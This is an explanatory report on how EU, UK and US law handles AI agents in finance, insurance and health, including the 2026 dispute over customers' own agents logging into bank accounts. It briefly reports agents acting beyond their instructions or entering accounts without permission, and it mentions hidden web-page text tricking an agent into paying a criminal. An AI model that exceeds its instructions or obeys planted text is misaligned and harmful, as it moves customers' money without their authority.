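The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to uses it lists as high-risk. These include evaluating people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Firms that use AI systems for these purposes must monitor how they work, keep their logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee them. The overseers must be able to recognise automation bias. A person harmed by a decision based on a listed system can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

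Much of the work that agents do in these sectors seems to fall outside the high-risk list. The list doesn't mention ordinary customer support, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk. For private insurers, it covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not claims, and it omits home and motor insurance. The creditworthiness entry explicitly exempts software that detects financial fraud. The justice entry covers tools for judges, but not tools for lawyers who draft contracts. A clinic's agent that sorts routine appointment requests may not count as emergency triage, even though a request can turn out to be an emergency. Rules on medical devices may apply to that agent instead.

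Even for the listed uses, these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the EU has postponed them from August 2026.

Until then, the broader protection comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. A firm can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them or the customer explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer ask for a person to step in, give their side and contest the result. The effect would probably be significant enough for a refused insurance claim but not for a refused $35 refund.

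Firms can't avoid Article 22 by having someone sign decisions without reading them. European regulators say in their guidance that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result, and that token involvement isn't enough. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, ruling in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose staff almost always follow a forecast could be making automated decisions even if an employee signs each one.

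Britain loosened its version of this right in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which gives firms more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must still tell customers about these decisions and let them contest the outcome and have a person intervene.

### Customers' own agents

A different dispute broke out in October 2026 over agents that work for the customer. The customer gives an AI assistant her bank password, and the assistant logs in as her. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* traces the dispute to Meta's launch of its assistant Muse a few weeks earlier.

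On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks had detected AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. According to Gulf News, some had attempted actions that appeared to go beyond their instructions, and others had contacted the banks' call centres. An Axios reporter said in an interview, summarised by The Blaze, that many agents seemed to have valid logins but others appeared to have entered without permission. The investor David Sacks replied that most of this was customers sharing their passwords, which may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack.

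It's hard to say how common the problem is. Morgan Stanley said it hadn't seen any rogue agents on its systems. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move money, according to National Law Review, which is very few for a firm of its size. But according to the same article, a bank's systems can't distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer, and the agent leaves no separate audit trail. If so, banks may detect only a small share of these agents.

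| Bank | Position on outside agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Bars them from acting in accounts; from January 2027, its terms treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own |
| Citi | Bars them from logging in or making transactions; holds customers responsible for what agents do |
| Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab | Block them |
| Bank of America | Restricts them and wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
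| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's risk, and may block particular tools |
| PNC | From December, bars transactions by agents unless it has permitted them |
| Citizens, Ally | Warn customers that they are responsible for agents they authorise |

Several of these banks still let approved services read balances and transactions but not move money. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* adds that Citi's new terms apply only to third-party agents, so customers take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

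Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from them. National Law Review's summary is stronger. It says the agreement treats all transactions that an agent initiates as authorised and disclaims any duty to monitor them.

Banks have good security reasons for keeping agents out, but they could also lose money by letting them in. The average checking account pays about 0.1% interest, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. An agent that moved $10,000 of idle savings to one of these alternatives would earn the customer at least $320 more a year, at the bank's expense. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

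The reports of 22 October included no confirmed customer losses. Later accounts, including Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*, describe new warnings and terms but don't identify anyone who lost money. This is mildly reassuring, but some losses may have gone unnoticed, since customers who let an agent manage their finances may not read their statements.

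### What a bank's terms can't change

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, limit a US bank customer's liability for unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. The main exception is that a customer who gives someone access to her account is responsible for that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even when a relative or colleague exceeds the authority she gave.

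If courts treat an agent like that relative, a customer whose agent pays too much will generally bear the loss, and the new terms only repeat existing law. The result is probably the same if courts treat the agent as a mere tool, because the customer would then have made the payment herself.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* include the example of a customer who shares her account details with a company for a legitimate purpose, and a hacker then steals them from the company and takes her money. That transfer is unauthorised, and no contract can waive her rights. Carelessness doesn't increase her liability either, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. So TechRadar's summary, that Citi's customers are fully at fault even if their agent "gets hacked", probably overstates what a bank can enforce.

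| What happens | Likely treatment under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The customer's agent misunderstands her and pays $2,000 instead of $200 | Authorised |
| The agent pays again after she has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Unauthorised |
| A hacker steals her password from the agent's maker and moves her money | Unauthorised |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into paying a criminal | Unclear |
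| The bank's own agent sends $2,000 instead of $200 | An incorrect transfer, which the bank must correct |

The fourth case is hard because the criminal never obtains the password. The bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access and the agent made the payment. She can reply that the criminal initiated it and that she never gave him authority. The Bureau's answers on unauthorised transfers date from 2021, when few people faced this problem. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

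Much of such a dispute would depend on evidence the bank doesn't have. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The agent's maker stores the conversation in which she gave her instructions. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is working with agent providers to avoid cases in which customers can't trace money an agent has moved. Meta is developing a protocol, Poppy, that would tell a company when an agent is acting for a customer. That would help banks identify agents, but they would also need a record of the limits each customer set.

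A federal open banking rule could let agents connect more safely, using their own permissions instead of the customer's password. A court has blocked enforcement of the 2024 version, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a proposed revision to the White House for review in August 2026.

### Remedies that start with a complaint

Regulation E requires a bank to investigate a reported error promptly, without waiting for the customer to send more information, and to correct it within one business day of confirming it. But these duties begin when the customer reports the error, and she has 60 days to do so from when the bank sends the statement showing the transfer.

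Suppose a bank's agent pays a customer's electricity company $400 instead of $40, and the bank sends her statement on 31 March. The bank has to follow the federal procedure for resolving errors if she reports the payment on 30 May, but not if she reports it a week later, though she may have other claims. If the agent wrongly told her that it was too late to dispute a charge, that mistake won't appear on any statement.

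Most other remedies depend on the customer in the same way. Moffatt learned from Air Canada's employees that the chatbot had been wrong. A patient can appeal a denial because she gets a letter, but nobody notifies her when an agent misjudges her symptoms. The GDPR lets a customer contest an automated decision and ask for her data, but she must first suspect that something is wrong. Even then, the firm usually holds the transcript, the tool calls and the ledger, while she may have only her memory of the chat.

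A few duties apply even if no customer complains. Medicare's rule and the state laws on denials require the review before the patient is told of a denial, and inspectors can sample cases on their own initiative, as they did with the Medicare Advantage denials. Britain's Consumer Duty goes furthest for bank customers. If a firm learns from complaints, its own monitoring or any other source that it has caused customers foreseeable harm, it must act to put things right, with compensation where appropriate. A bank that never compares its agent's messages with its ledger may find no harm to compensate, but it would then have to explain to its regulator how it was monitoring outcomes.
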